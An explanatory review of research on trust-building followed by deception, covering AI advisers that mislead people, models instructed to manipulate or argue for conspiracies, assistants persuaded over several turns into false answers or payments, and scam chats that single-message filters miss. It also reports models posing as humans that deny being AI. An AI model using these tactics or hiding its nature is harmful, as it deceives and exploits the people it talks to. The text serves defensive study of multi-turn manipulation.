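| 3, AI | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3, AI | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4, AI | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |
| 4, human | Yes | 51% | 45% | – |

Experiment 3, with 420 students, comes closest to testing trust-building followed by a switch to deception. The AI adviser's final claim was always false and concerned the question each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95 per cent on average). After four accurate rounds that participants could confirm, the adviser talked 67 per cent of them out of their correct answer, compared with 21 per cent after four wrong rounds.

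When participants never learned the correct answers, the adviser's record made no detectable difference. The gap between 38 and 48 per cent was in the opposite direction from the one expected, but it was small enough to be chance. Experiment 2 had the same result for questions on which participants were unsure. Accuracy therefore increased an adviser's influence only when participants could see that the adviser was accurate. The budgeting adviser benefits from this because its tips are easy to check, while its claim about the Harbour Plan is not.

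Jones and colleagues had expected participants to notice bad advice without being told, as earlier experiments with human advisers suggested they might. They describe work by Yaniv and Kleinberger in which people guessing the years of historical events learned which advisers to trust without feedback, possibly because a wildly wrong date exposes a poor adviser. A choice between two answers reveals less, and an AI system can supply a plausible argument for either. In the early rounds of Experiment 3, participants without feedback did resist false claims more often than true ones, but they didn't come to distrust the adviser and were no harder to persuade in round 5.

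### A good record compared with no record

The gap between 67 and 21 per cent reflects the difference between a good record and a terrible one. A manipulator deciding whether to build trust first also needs to know whether a good record is better than no record. In Experiment 4, the AI adviser persuaded 83 per cent of the participants who disagreed with it in round 1, when it had no record. After four accurate rounds it persuaded 90 per cent, an increase that wasn't statistically significant. Jones and colleagues conclude that trust in AI advisers starts high and is easier to lose than to gain.

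This comparison understates the gain, as the researchers point out, because about 80 per cent of its round 1 claims were true, but only half of its round 5 claims were. They therefore also took a baseline from round 1 of the group whose adviser was right only half the time. The AI adviser persuaded 74 per cent there, compared with 90 per cent in the other group after four accurate rounds (p = 0.041). Another correction for the same problem gave weaker evidence (p = 0.098), and the researchers hadn't planned either analysis in advance. The best available estimate from these experiments is a gain of around 16 percentage points, but it could be considerably smaller. For human advisers the corresponding figures were 50 and 51 per cent, so four accurate rounds gave them no visible advantage.

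The difference between AI and human advisers may come from how well they argued. The human advisers were ordinary participants who often didn't understand the position they had to defend. Even when arguing for the correct answer, they made false statements in 35 per cent of conversations, compared with about 5 per cent for the AI. Their partners could learn that the answer was right and still see that the explanation was poor. A professional fraudster who prepares his tips would probably not have this problem, so the result is only weak evidence that human manipulators gain nothing from being accurate first.

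In Experiment 3, the AI adviser was equally accurate in two groups, but only one group received feedback confirming this. Participants in that group were persuaded 67 per cent of the time, against 38 per cent in the other. The 29-point gap may not be due only to the adviser's visible accuracy, because the feedback also showed participants that they had been wrong about two questions on which they had felt confident. Some may have yielded in round 5 because they had lost faith in their own judgement, whatever they thought of the adviser.

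Accuracy could build reliance even without conversation. Some participants in Experiment 3 saw only one line from the AI adviser giving its answer, with no argument. With feedback, 25 per cent followed a false line after four accurate ones, compared with 6 per cent after four wrong ones. Conversation made the adviser more persuasive overall, but Jones and colleagues found no clear evidence that it increased the effect of a good record. People may treat an adviser's past accuracy as a reason to rely on its next answer, much as they would with a thermometer.

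Participants were poor at telling why an adviser was wrong. After four false claims with feedback, they rated honest error and deliberate deception as almost equally likely. The opportunists in Bénabou and Laroque's model depend on this confusion.

These experiments cover only part of what a manipulator does. Participants had nothing to lose by being wrong, and the researchers measured their answers immediately after a few minutes of chat. The early and final questions were of the same kind, so a good record on the early ones was relevant to the final claim. The experiments therefore don't show how readily people extend trust from one subject to another, such as from grocery prices to investments.

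### Warmth, authority and pressure

Romance baiting relies more on affection than on correct answers, and the evidence on affection is weaker because the researchers in these experiments did not randomly assign it. Jones and colleagues classified the tactics in their 3,563 conversations and found that flattery was the most consistently linked to success. When the AI adviser flattered the participant in its opening message, the odds of persuasion were about 2.5 times as high, after adjusting for how the participant had opened the conversation. Advisers may still have been more likely to flatter people who already seemed ready to agree. GPT-5 was also highly persuasive even though it flattered participants in only 8 per cent of comparable conversations, compared with 40 per cent for GPT-4.5.

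Claiming authority seems to persuade people less than earning it. In Jones and colleagues' data, appeals to authority were associated with failure, although the link disappeared once they took other tactics into account. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (Moore, Goodman and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in 32 conversations between people and GPT-5 and in 750 debates from an earlier study. In both, messages that relied on credentials or credible sources were associated with less persuasion. This doesn't prove that such appeals backfire, because an AI system may resort to them when it is already failing to persuade.

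The largest of these studies, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), examined open pressure in nine Google DeepMind experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, or on which of two investment funds or two food supplements to choose. A third of them then read one-sided information cards. The others had at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden goal of steering them towards one option. The researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics such as guilt, fear or false urgency with half of this group, and gave it only the goal for the other half, with instructions not to deceive or invent information. Afterwards participants could act on their view, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of a bonus payment.

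In the policy experiments, the model used at least one of eight manipulative tactics in 30.3 per cent of its messages when told to, and in 8.8 per cent when given only the goal. On policy and investments, both versions generally changed opinions more than the cards did. The version told to manipulate had more influence than the version given only the goal in only a few comparisons, such as strengthening people's existing preference for a fund. Appeals to guilt and fear were associated with less persuasion, while disparaging other people and casting doubt on the target's surroundings were associated with more. Akbulut and colleagues didn't correct these associations for the number of comparisons they made, so some may be due to chance.

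The study did not vary how accurate the model was early in the conversation, and its control group read cards instead of talking to a model that skipped the trust phase. The eight tactics it scored leave out flattery and rapport, so a conversation with a long trust phase could score zero. The study does provide evidence that a manipulator can be effective with few recognisable pressure tactics.

In the same study, participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. In the health experiments, the version of the model with only a goal was worse than the cards at strengthening an existing preference. These findings are a reason not to generalise from small samples. A result from American students answering physics questions, for example, may be a poor guide to how people elsewhere respond to an investment offer.

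### When belief moves within a conversation

Most of these experiments measure belief only before and after a conversation, so they don't show how it changes during the conversation. Moore and colleagues asked people how far they agreed with a statement, such as that social media makes people stupid, and repeated the question after every message from an AI system arguing the other side. They analysed 255 conversations, most with GPT-5 and many limited to four turns.

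The researchers sorted 84 of the belief records by shape to find typical patterns. In one group of 44, people hardly moved, ending about 4 points out of 100 closer to the AI's position. The other 40 people ended about 44 points closer, making most of that move early and then drifting part of the way back. The sorting method always produces as many groups as the researcher requests, so the two groups may be the ends of a continuous range instead of two kinds of people. Asking for a rating after every message may also have made people more aware of their own changes of mind.

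Moore and colleagues did not vary early accuracy either. The AI system argued its case from the first message, so the early changes in people's views show how they respond to open persuasion, not to a switch from trust-building to manipulation. If people respond to a switch in the same way, much of the damage would follow within a message or two, and a warning several turns later would come after many targets had changed their minds.

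Their study also raises doubts about tests that replace human targets with language models. It compared human belief records with those of an ordinary language model playing the target. Another model rated how human the behaviour looked, giving real people 80 out of 100 and the simulated ones about 65. A naive persuader also swayed the ordinary model too easily. A simulated target that updated an explicit set of related beliefs at each turn scored 81, but a language model gave that rating too.

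### Misleading people with accurate claims, and undoing it

A trust phase consists of good content, but accurate statements can also be used to deceive directly. *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,724 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then discussed it with GPT-4o, which the researchers had told to argue either for or against it.

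In the first experiment, which used a version of the model with its safeguards removed, arguing for the theory raised belief by 13.7 points out of 100 and arguing against it lowered belief by 12.1. The standard model produced similar changes, 11.9 points up and 12.9 down. The two effects did not differ significantly in size in either experiment, so falsehood was about as persuasive as correction on average. Very large changes were more often away from a theory than towards one. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved 40 points or more away, and 8 per cent moved that far towards.

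People also trusted AI more after the conversation, including those whom the model had just misled. On a seven-point scale, agreement that they generally trust AI technologies rose by 0.51 after the model argued for the conspiracy and by 0.37 after it argued against. Participants rated the model's arguments as stronger, and the model as more cooperative, when it argued for the conspiracy. They had chosen theories that they found partly credible, so a model arguing for one was partly agreeing with them. A manipulator may thus gain trust during the deception as well as before it, so a target's growing trust doesn't show that the conversation is honest.

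In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the standard model to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Belief in the conspiracies then rose by only 4.8 points when the model argued for them, while it reduced belief about as well as before when it argued against them. The increase was smaller partly because the model failed to argue for the theory in about 15 per cent of conversations. In many of these, it began by supporting the theory but ended up arguing against it as it brought in the facts. But even when the model did as asked, the effect was about two thirds smaller than in the second experiment.

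Instructing the model to be accurate reduced the harm but did not remove it, and the remaining effect came largely from true statements. In the third experiment, an automated fact-checker rated the accuracy of the model's claims at an average of 90 out of 100 when it argued for conspiracies and 91 when it argued against them. The model could still emphasise suggestive facts and leave out the context that would explain them. Across all three experiments, even the most accurate quarter of conversations promoting a conspiracy raised belief by 8 to 13 points.

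None of the three experiments varied early accuracy separately. The instruction applied to the whole conversation, so no group talked to a model that was accurate for several messages and then switched to false claims. Such a group would have been simple to add, and comparing it with a group whose model made false claims from the start would show whether the accurate opening made the later false claims more persuasive.

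Costello and colleagues also tested whether they could undo the effect. After the model had argued for a conspiracy, the researchers told participants that it might have misled them and checked that they understood. In a second conversation, an AI identified the false claims and corrected them one by one. Belief fell from its level after the misleading conversation by 17.7 points in the first experiment and 14.6 in the second. In both, participants ended up believing the theory slightly less than they had at the start.

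This is encouraging, but the conditions favoured the correction. It came immediately, and the researchers told participants that the first model had been deceptive before showing them any counterargument. The experiments don't separate the effect of that announcement from the effect of the corrected facts. The reversal was also in belief in the theory. The researchers measured the rise in trust in AI before the correction, so that measurement can't show whether the correction reduced trust. A victim of romance baiting may have spent months with the fraudster and already sent money before anyone offers a correction, and the fraudster can keep writing to dispute it.

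## How AI assistants respond when they are the target

Manipulation can lead an AI assistant to assert a false claim or to comply with a request that it would have refused at the start. Suppose an assistant manages a family's accounts, with a standing instruction not to pay any new recipient until a family member confirms by phone. The adviser from the budgeting conversation joins the chat and gives the assistant the same six sound tips. If the assistant then tells the family that the Harbour Plan cannot lose money, it has adopted the adviser's false claim. If it sends £2,000 without waiting for the call, it has complied with a request it should have refused, regardless of what it has said about the plan.

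Earlier turns can cause either failure because they are part of the context from which the model generates each reply. In *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*, Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) say a model's belief has shifted if it answers the same question differently after text has built up in its context, and its behaviour has shifted if it acts differently. That text includes the assistant's own messages. By turn 7 the family's assistant has agreed with the adviser six times, and another agreement would fit the pattern. There is some evidence that models are influenced by words that appear to be their own. *Exploring the Impact of Instruction-Tuning on LLM's Susceptibility to Misinformation* (2025) tested four open models before and after instruction tuning, the training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Before tuning, they were most susceptible to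 misinformation in the assistant's turns. Tuning shifted their susceptibility towards the user's turns.

A model may also act on a claim that it has just rated as untrustworthy. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed five models 196 fabricated notices about payments, passwords, schedules and similar matters. Each model rated a notice's credibility from 1 to 7, then received a user's request to act on it, along with simulated tools for doing so. When the models rated a notice 3 or lower, they still took the harmful action in 27 per cent (Gemini-3.6-Flash) to 99 per cent (Qwen3-14B) of cases. No trust-building phase came before the notices, and the direct request explains part of the result, since the models acted less often without that request. Even so, testers can't assume that an assistant that gives sceptical answers will also decline to act.

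### Counting changed answers

Researchers usually measure the first failure by the persuasion success rate, the share of facts on which a model gives the false answer after the persuasion attempt. If a persuader argues for 200 false claims and the model then gives the false answer on 70, the rate is 35 per cent. The rate needs a baseline, because if the model already gave 30 of those 70 false answers beforehand, persuasion changed at most 40 answers.

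Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, tested six models on 1,236 yes/no questions about general knowledge, medical research and whether a text is hateful. GPT-4o wrote up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer, using repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. The researchers tested each type of appeal in a plain version and six variations. In the variations, the persuader claimed to belong to the model's own group or to be its supervisor, the messages had politer wording or added statistics, or the researchers used the system prompt to tell the target model that it had low self-esteem or a tendency to confirmation bias.

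The table gives the share of questions on which each model went from the right answer to the wrong one within four plain messages, averaged over the four types of appeal.

| Model | General knowledge | Medical research | Hateful texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.0% | 57.1% | 11.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-7B | 42.1% | 71.2% | 38.9% |
| Qwen 2.5-72B | 39.3% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 54.7% | 87.3% | 92.8% |
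| Mistral 7B | 91.1% | 95.3% | 54.5% |
| Llama 3.2-3B | 95.7% | 98.5% | 95.3% |

(Huang and colleagues report the reverse figure, 100 minus the share misled, as robustness. Their formula divides by all questions, so one that a model got wrong at the start would count as resistance.)

Larger models were not reliably harder to mislead. Qwen 2.5-72B did worse overall than the version a tenth of its size. On average, models did worst on medical questions, which is worrying for anyone planning to use one in a clinic. In Llama 3.2-3B, 82.5 per cent of the changes came after just one persuasive message, so a manipulator would have had little reason to build trust first.

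No single appeal worked best on every model. The low self-esteem prompt raised the share of questions on which GPT-4o-mini was misled by about 19 percentage points on average. Posing as a supervisor lowered that share for Mistral 7B on general knowledge from 91.1 to 72.6 per cent. Claiming to belong to the same group, the appeal closest to rapport, made GPT-4o-mini slightly harder to mislead in all three subjects and Qwen 2.5-7B slightly easier. But the persuader claimed this bond without doing anything to earn it, so the result is weak evidence about the effect of a real trust phase.

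### Asking again

A model's reply to a persuader doesn't reliably show whether its answer has changed, because the model can reject a claim in its reply and still choose the false answer when asked directly. Huang and colleagues therefore asked the question again after each persuasive message, in a separate prompt that allowed only "yes" or "no", and recorded which word the model gave the higher probability. They left this exchange out of the conversation so that it couldn't affect later turns.

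A test can detect whether a model has been persuaded only while the persuasive messages are still part of the conversation, because persuasion in a chat doesn't change the model's weights, the numbers set during training. If a tester removes the whole conversation and asks again, the model gives its original answer, apart from random variation. The difference between the answer inside the conversation and the answer in a fresh one measures the conversation's effect, and the fresh answer can also serve as a defence against manipulation.

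Asking extra questions can distort the result. When Huang and colleagues had models state their confidence along with each answer, average robustness fell in 12 of 18 combinations of model and subject. GPT-4o-mini's largest drop, from 85.3 to 36.1 per cent, was on general knowledge with the confirmation-bias prompt. The credibility rating in Kanaan and colleagues' experiment had the opposite effect. Without it, harmful actions rose by 15 points on average, and from 29 to 48 per cent for Gemini-3.6-Flash. Testers should therefore run at least some trials with only questions that the assistant would face in normal use.

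### Persuaders that fit the argument to the fact

A persuader can also succeed more often by choosing a suitable argument, without building trust. Ju, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *On the Adaptive Psychological Persuasion of Large Language Models*, had GPT-4o and three smaller open models try to convince one another of false facts, such as that the writer Eugen Roth worked in Paris instead of Munich. When the models chose their own tactics, they tended to repeat themselves, and even the most successful persuader had a success rate barely above 50 per cent. GPT-4o was by far the hardest to convince.

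Ju and colleagues then told the persuaders to use one of eleven tactics from psychology. Presenting the claim as scarce information raised the success rate against Llama-3.1-8B by 15 per cent, while wording that was easy to process worked well against GPT-4o. For most models, no tactic was best in all four subject areas. The researchers therefore trained the three open models on examples of successful and failed messages, drawn from 3,000 facts. The trained persuaders did better than the originals with most tactics and used a wider range of tactics without being told to.

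The persuasion success rate fell clearly for every model when the researchers rephrased the question, and answers about related facts mostly stayed correct. In many cases, the model may have adopted a false answer to one wording of the question without revising anything related to it. A high success rate therefore doesn't mean that an assistant will apply the false claim consistently.

Fabricated evidence can influence advice as well as factual answers. *The Facade of Truth* (2026) compared responses to 800 requests for advice, such as whether to get vaccinated, before and after adding made-up evidence. The evidence changed 29 per cent of GPT-5's suggestions and 37.6 per cent of Qwen2.5-72B's, often replacing cautious advice with potentially harmful advice.

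### Reading persuasion from activations

Researchers have also looked for persuasion in a model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. In *How Do LLMs Persuade?*, Jaipersaud, Krueger and Lubana (2025) trained linear probes, which are simple statistical classifiers, on the activations of Llama-3.2-3B as it processed invented conversations. After each turn, a probe estimated the probability that the persuasion had succeeded.

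The probes were scored by AUROC, the probability that a probe ranks a random persuaded conversation above a random unpersuaded one, so 0.5 is chance. In dialogues between AI systems, the score reached a perfect 1 at the second-last turn, though GPT-4 supplied the labels. In conversations where one person asked another to donate to charity, the score was low during the early greetings and small talk and peaked around the middle, where most of the persuading took place. In one failed attempt at persuasion, the probe's estimate jumped at the end because the participants wished each other a nice day.

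The model that supplied these activations read transcripts of conversations it took no part in, and in the charity conversations the target was a person. The probes therefore classify text and can't show what happens inside an assistant as it changes its answer. Asking Llama-3.2-3B directly worked best at roughly the same turns as the probes did, so the activations may hold little information about timing that the model can't express in words. To find out whether an assistant is being persuaded, researchers would need to probe it during its own conversation.

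### The newest models

The models in these experiments are mostly small or old, but newer ones still have the problem. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, 2026) gave multiple-choice questions to two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Terra and Luna, and two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Sonnet 5. They took questions that a model answered correctly, then added one sentence endorsing a plausible wrong option. All four models sometimes changed their answers, and did so more often when the sentence cited an expert or a textbook than when the user just stated a belief.

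The researchers also described the source as correct 20, 50 or 90 per cent of the time. The models followed its false answer more often as the figure rose, even though the source had not demonstrated that accuracy in the conversation. A manipulator might therefore get some of the benefit of a good record by claiming to have one. Citing a tool had a similar effect, since most models followed a user who reported a lookup tool's result nearly as often as they followed the tool itself.

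Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78 per cent of users' suggestions, while Claude Opus 5 adopted only 21 per cent. Half of the suggestions were correct, so the figures measure willingness to change an answer, not just gullibility. Each suggestion also came with only one sentence of support, whereas Huang and colleagues used up to four messages of argument, so the old and new models can't be ranked on one scale. But these two models from the same generation differed by a factor of nearly four, so testing a particular model would tell a buyer more than its release date.

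### Separating trust from length, repetition and pressure

None of these results shows whether a trust phase makes an assistant easier to mislead. An assistant that accepts a false claim after six good tips may be responding to the accuracy of the tips or to the length of the conversation. If the manipulator also repeats the claim or pushes the assistant to accept it, the repetition or pressure could be the cause.

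A test with three conditions would separate the effect of earlier accuracy from the effect of conversation length. The tester makes the same claim, in the same words, after six accurate turns, after six irrelevant turns of equal length, and with no earlier turns. If the assistant accepts the claim in 60, 45 and 40 per cent of trials respectively, accuracy adds 15 percentage points and length adds 5. With 400 trials in each condition, the margin of error on either difference is about 7 points, so the tester could be fairly confident that accuracy has an effect, but not that length does. Making the claim only once, without urging the assistant to accept it, prevents repetition and pressure from affecting the results.

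The irrelevant turns should also invite agreement, because accurate tips lead the assistant to agree repeatedly, and that habit could have its own effect. *Is Length Really A Liability?* (2026) uses four openings before a yes/no question. One of them, a series of procedural confirmations with no content, would be suitable here. The others are conversation on the question's topic, ambiguous references, and attempts to push the model towards the wrong answer. None of the openings has someone make accurate claims and then a false one. A tester could also have a different person make the final claim. If the assistant accepts it just as readily, trust in the original adviser is not the cause.

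The experiment on rapport by Buyl and colleagues, described earlier, comes closest to this design. On 434 contentious questions, the argument alone changed 36 per cent of GPT-4o's answers, 78 per cent of Gemini's and 60 per cent of DeepSeek's, and rapport raised these rates further. But when the researchers asked DeepSeek to invest larger sums with its partner, it invested less after trust-building than without it. The experiment had no condition with irrelevant turns, so some of the increase in changed answers may come from having any conversation beforehand. The early turns were also social and contained no record of accurate claims.

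Other experiments set the level of trust at the start instead of building it. In *Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026), a simulated customer detected fewer lies when it started with higher trust, although the agent lied at about the same rate. This suggests that existing trust helps a deceiver, but not that accurate turns create that trust.

The effect of a conversation's length is hard to separate from the effect of persuasion. Geng and colleagues ran conversations of up to ten rounds in which one model argued with another about moral dilemmas and safety questions. When the persuader relied on information, GPT-5 changed its stated position in 72.7 per cent of cases and Claude Sonnet 4 in 27.2 per cent. Stated positions shifted early, while changes in the models' behaviour kept growing as the conversation went on. But each extra round added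 another argument, so length and pressure rose together. The researchers also chose safety questions on which the models disagreed, and a model may be easier to persuade on those.

Models also changed their views without a persuader. After reading long political texts, GPT-5's answers shifted on 13.5 per cent of survey questions and Grok 4's on 27.2 per cent. For some conservative texts the shift grew with the amount read, but for progressive ones it mostly came early or not at all. The texts were relevant to the questions, so these results don't show what effect irrelevant material of the same length would have.

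On compliance, Li, Wulianghai and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, report controlled comparisons which suggest that deliberate ordering across turns matters more than conversation length.

The three-way comparison could also show whether models, like people, need feedback to benefit from a good record. In Jones and colleagues' study, an adviser's accuracy made a difference only when participants learned the correct answers. A model may already know that the six tips are right, and could recognise an accurate partner without feedback. A tester could check this by using facts the model knows in one set of trials and facts it doesn't know in another.

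### When an assistant should believe a reliable partner

A good assistant ought to change its mind when someone reliable corrects it. Suppose it is 80 per cent sure that the answer to a yes/no question is no, and a partner who is right about such questions 90 per cent of the time says yes. By Bayes' rule the probability of yes becomes

(0.2 × 0.9) / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.69,

so the assistant should switch. If it had been 95 per cent sure, the figure would be 0.32, and it should keep its answer with less confidence. Shapira and colleagues accordingly judge a change of answer by the support available at the time, and not by whether the new answer turns out to be true.

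The researchers also found that gullibility and useful open-mindedness are hard to separate. Claude Opus 5, which resisted users' suggestions best, accepted only 27 per cent of suggestions from sources described as trustworthy, compared with 98 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5. When the researchers disabled 1,000 of several billion weights in two small open models to reduce deference to users' false claims, the models also accepted fewer accurate corrections from reliable sources. Anyone who trains a model to resist persuasion should therefore test it on accurate corrections as well as false claims.

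The Bayes calculation is sound only if the partner's 90 per cent applies to the claim at hand. It does when a family member who has correctly reported six bills reports a seventh. The claim is the same kind, she has no reason to lie, and the next bank statement would reveal a mistake. None of this holds for the adviser's claim about the Harbour Plan, so the assistant should look for the plan's terms instead.

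Requests for action need a stricter standard, since being right about grocery prices doesn't give anyone authority over the family's money. New information, such as the confirming phone call, can still justify a payment that the assistant refused earlier. The assistant can ask whether the same request, with the same support, would have been acceptable as the first message of the conversation, because six good tips don't make an unacceptable request acceptable.

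## Why filters that read one message at a time miss it

A single-message filter treats every message as if it were the first in its conversation. That works when a request is improper by itself, such as one for another person's password. But a message asking someone to move £2,000 into a savings plan tonight could come from their spouse, so the message alone gives the filter little basis for blocking it.

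### A harmful conversation made of acceptable turns

Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik (2026), in *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, call this failure conversational risk accumulation and define it formally. A session S is a sequence of turns t₁ to tₙ, each made up of a user's message and the reply. The label y(S) is 1 if the session as a whole violates a policy and 0 if it doesn't. A single-message filter gives each turn a risk score g(tᵢ) between 0 and 1. Another score, G(tᵢ | S₁…ᵢ₋₁), also uses the turns that came before. Risk has accumulated if

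y(S) = 1, max g(tᵢ) < τ, and max G(tᵢ | S₁…ᵢ₋₁) ≥ θ for some G,

where τ is the threshold for a single turn and θ the threshold for the session. In words, the session is harmful and every turn scores too low for the filter to flag it, yet a score that uses the history crosses its own threshold.

The budgeting conversation meets this definition with the invented scores below, if τ is 0.6 and θ is 0.7.

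| Turn | Adviser's message | Turn alone (g) | With history (G) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 6 | Sound budgeting tips | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 7 | The Harbour Plan cannot lose money | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 8 | Move £2,000 into it this evening | 0.45 | 0.80 |

On its own, turn 8 contains a product, a sum and a deadline, as many honest messages do. Together with turn 7, it is a request for £2,000 backed only by an undocumented guarantee. The six tips add almost nothing to the score, so a filter that read only the last two messages would do about as well here. It would do worse against a romance-baiting fraudster, who may first mention his talent for investing weeks before he asks for money.

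Lowering τ to 0.4 would let the filter catch turns 7 and 8, but the filter would also block an honest adviser who correctly says that an insured deposit is safe.

Whether a conversation fits the definition depends partly on the filter. If a better single-message filter scored turn 8 at 0.65, the same eight turns would no longer count as accumulated risk. The condition on G also needs a limit on false positives, since giving every conversation a score of 1 would satisfy it.

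Mishra and colleagues list five ways in which risk accumulates, and trust-building doesn't fit neatly into any of them. The closest is context poisoning, where an attacker plants misleading content in the conversation history and the system later treats it as trusted. The budgeting conversation differs because its early content is correct.

Their experiments offer some evidence that harm can be clear from a full transcript. GPT-4o-mini read 240 complete eight-turn test conversations, half of them harmful and half harmless on matching topics, and separated the two groups perfectly. A score that tracked only how far a conversation had moved from its opening had an AUROC of 0.55, barely above chance. But the researchers generated the conversations from templates, which probably made the harmful ones easier to recognise. They also didn't ask GPT-4o-mini to judge each turn alone, so the comparison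 can't show how much a capable single-message filter would have missed.

### Three vendor filters and a week of friendly messages

Gressel and colleagues tested filters on romance baiting. They chose three that vendors offer to developers: Meta's Llama Guard 3, OpenAI's Moderation API and Google's Perspective API. They could not ethically send real victims' chats to outside companies, so they had GPT-4.1 write 250 conversations in each of four categories. Each romance-baiting dialogue covered seven days, with 30 to 50 turns a day, and included flattery, invented hardships, hints of wealth and talk of a shared future.

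The researchers ran each tool on every turn and counted a conversation as flagged if any message triggered the tool. The table shows the share of conversations each tool flagged.

| Conversations | Llama Guard 3 | OpenAI Moderation | Perspective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scams | 97.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| E-commerce scams | 75.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Romance baiting | 2.0% | 18.8% | 1.6% |
| Ordinary chats | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.0% |

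All three tools flagged a few romance-baiting dialogues, but Gressel and colleagues judged every flag to be a mistake. OpenAI's tool, for example, classified a message about "rooting for your awkwardness" as harassment. The researchers therefore report a detection rate of 0.0 per cent for romance baiting in their abstract.

Their results also include a figure labelled "FPR", which normally stands for false positive rate, the share of harmless conversations that are flagged. Here it is the share of flags that were wrong. For Llama Guard on e-commerce scams, it is 2.65 per cent, or 5 of the 189 conversations flagged. On ordinary chats it is 100 per cent, because Llama Guard flagged one of the 250 chats and any flag on a harmless chat is wrong. The usual false positive rate for those chats is 0.4 per cent.

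The 18.8 per cent of dialogues that OpenAI's tool flagged would normally count as recall, since they really were manipulative. But a moderator who opened one to look for harassment would find a friendly joke and close it. The length of the dialogues could explain much of the figure, because they ran to between 210 and 350 turns and one mistaken flag was enough to count the whole dialogue. If errors are independent, a tool that wrongly flags between one message in 1,700 and one in 1,000 will flag 18.8 per cent of conversations that long. A longer conversation gives a single-message filter more chances to make such an error, but the filter still judges each message without seeing the others.

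OpenAI and Google designed their tools mainly to find toxic and abusive language, and neither tool flagged any of the 500 tax and e-commerce scams. Their failure to catch romance baiting therefore can't be attributed to trust-building. Llama Guard, the third tool, is the useful comparison because its categories include non-violent crime and it caught most of those 500 scams. But GPT-4.1 had instructions to make the tax scams urgent and threatening, so Llama Guard's 97.6 per cent detection rate on them may overstate how many real tax scams it would catch.

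The romance-baiting dialogues also end in the trust phase, before the extraction stage, so the test can't show whether Llama Guard would have caught the request for money. A high detection rate on these dialogues wouldn't necessarily have shown that it can tell scams from honest courtships, because honest couples who meet online also flatter each other and talk about a future together, and the control set contained ordinary chats instead of honest courtships.

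The dialogues may differ from real ones, although Gressel and colleagues had GPT-4.1 check that the expected tactics were present and three experts on romance baiting review a random 40 per cent. Real scam workers, who paste from scripts to meet quotas, may write more crudely than GPT-4.1, which could make their messages easier for a filter to detect.

The test doesn't isolate the effect of reading one message at a time, either. Gressel and colleagues ran Llama Guard on each turn, although Mishra and colleagues note that it can read a conversation of several turns. When Mishra and colleagues gave full transcripts to a small version of Llama Guard 3, it separated harmful from harmless conversations almost perfectly in synthetic data. On a set with attacks written by people, its AUROC fell to 0.695. Neither set included romance baiting, so it is unclear how much the full history would have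 helped.

### Anthropic's reply and the researchers' answer

*AI Scammers Are Better at Building Trust Than Humans* (Greenberg, 2026) includes a reply from Anthropic, whose Claude model played the AI partner in the seven-day trial. Anthropic said that the model dated from early 2025 and was no longer available, that the company had since deployed new systems to detect fraud, and that it now tests how Claude handles romance scams before every launch. In these simulated chats, the company said, Claude Opus 5 behaved as it should from start to finish 97 per cent of the time.

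The 97 per cent figure for romance scams describes how the model behaved, not how many scams a filter caught. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, policy experts design the company's multi-turn tests by specifying a user's persona, aims and tactics, and an older Claude model writes that user's messages. Anthropic then reports the share of conversations in which the tested model behaved appropriately throughout. It runs these tests without the real-time probes and offline monitoring it uses in production. If the romance-scam test follows the same method, the new detection systems contributed nothing to the 97 per cent.

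The researchers answered that the figure probably applies to full scam conversations, including the appeal for a fake investment, and not to the friendly stage they had studied. This is plausible because, by Anthropic's description of its method, the simulated users gradually steer the model towards a harmful outcome. If Claude chats warmly for twenty turns and then refuses to recommend the investment, a grader could reasonably mark the whole conversation as appropriate. But a fraudster who always planned to make the pitch himself would still have got the twenty turns he wanted.

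Other results in the same document suggest that single-message tests can make a model look safer than it is. In child-safety tests without a system prompt, Claude Opus 5 responded harmlessly to 100 per cent of single harmful requests but behaved appropriately throughout only 86 per cent of multi-turn conversations. On claude.ai, with Anthropic's own system prompt, the multi-turn figure was 99 per cent. The single-message and multi-turn figures aren't directly comparable, because a conversation has more chances to go wrong than one message. Anthropic also says the model still needs work on requests with harmless-seeming framings, such as fiction or role-play.

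Gressel and colleagues also tested whether models told to pose as a person would admit to being an AI. In the original test, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 never did in 100 attempts each. In the recent test of newer models, Greenberg reports, ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 5 admitted it when the other party called the deception unethical and demanded the truth. When simply asked whether they were an AI or a bot, ChatGPT admitted it in fewer than half of conversations and Claude never did. Gemini 3.1 Pro never admitted it in either case. A target who simply asks still can't rely on the answer.

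### Messages, sessions and linked sessions

A defender can see a single message, a whole session, or several sessions that appear linked, perhaps by a shared account, payment card or backstory. In the budgeting case, a single message may show only the request for £2,000, while the whole session also shows the unsupported guarantee. Linked sessions might show that the same adviser gave the same six tips to fifty listeners and then offered all of them the Harbour Plan. Even the tips would then be a warning sign the next time they appeared.

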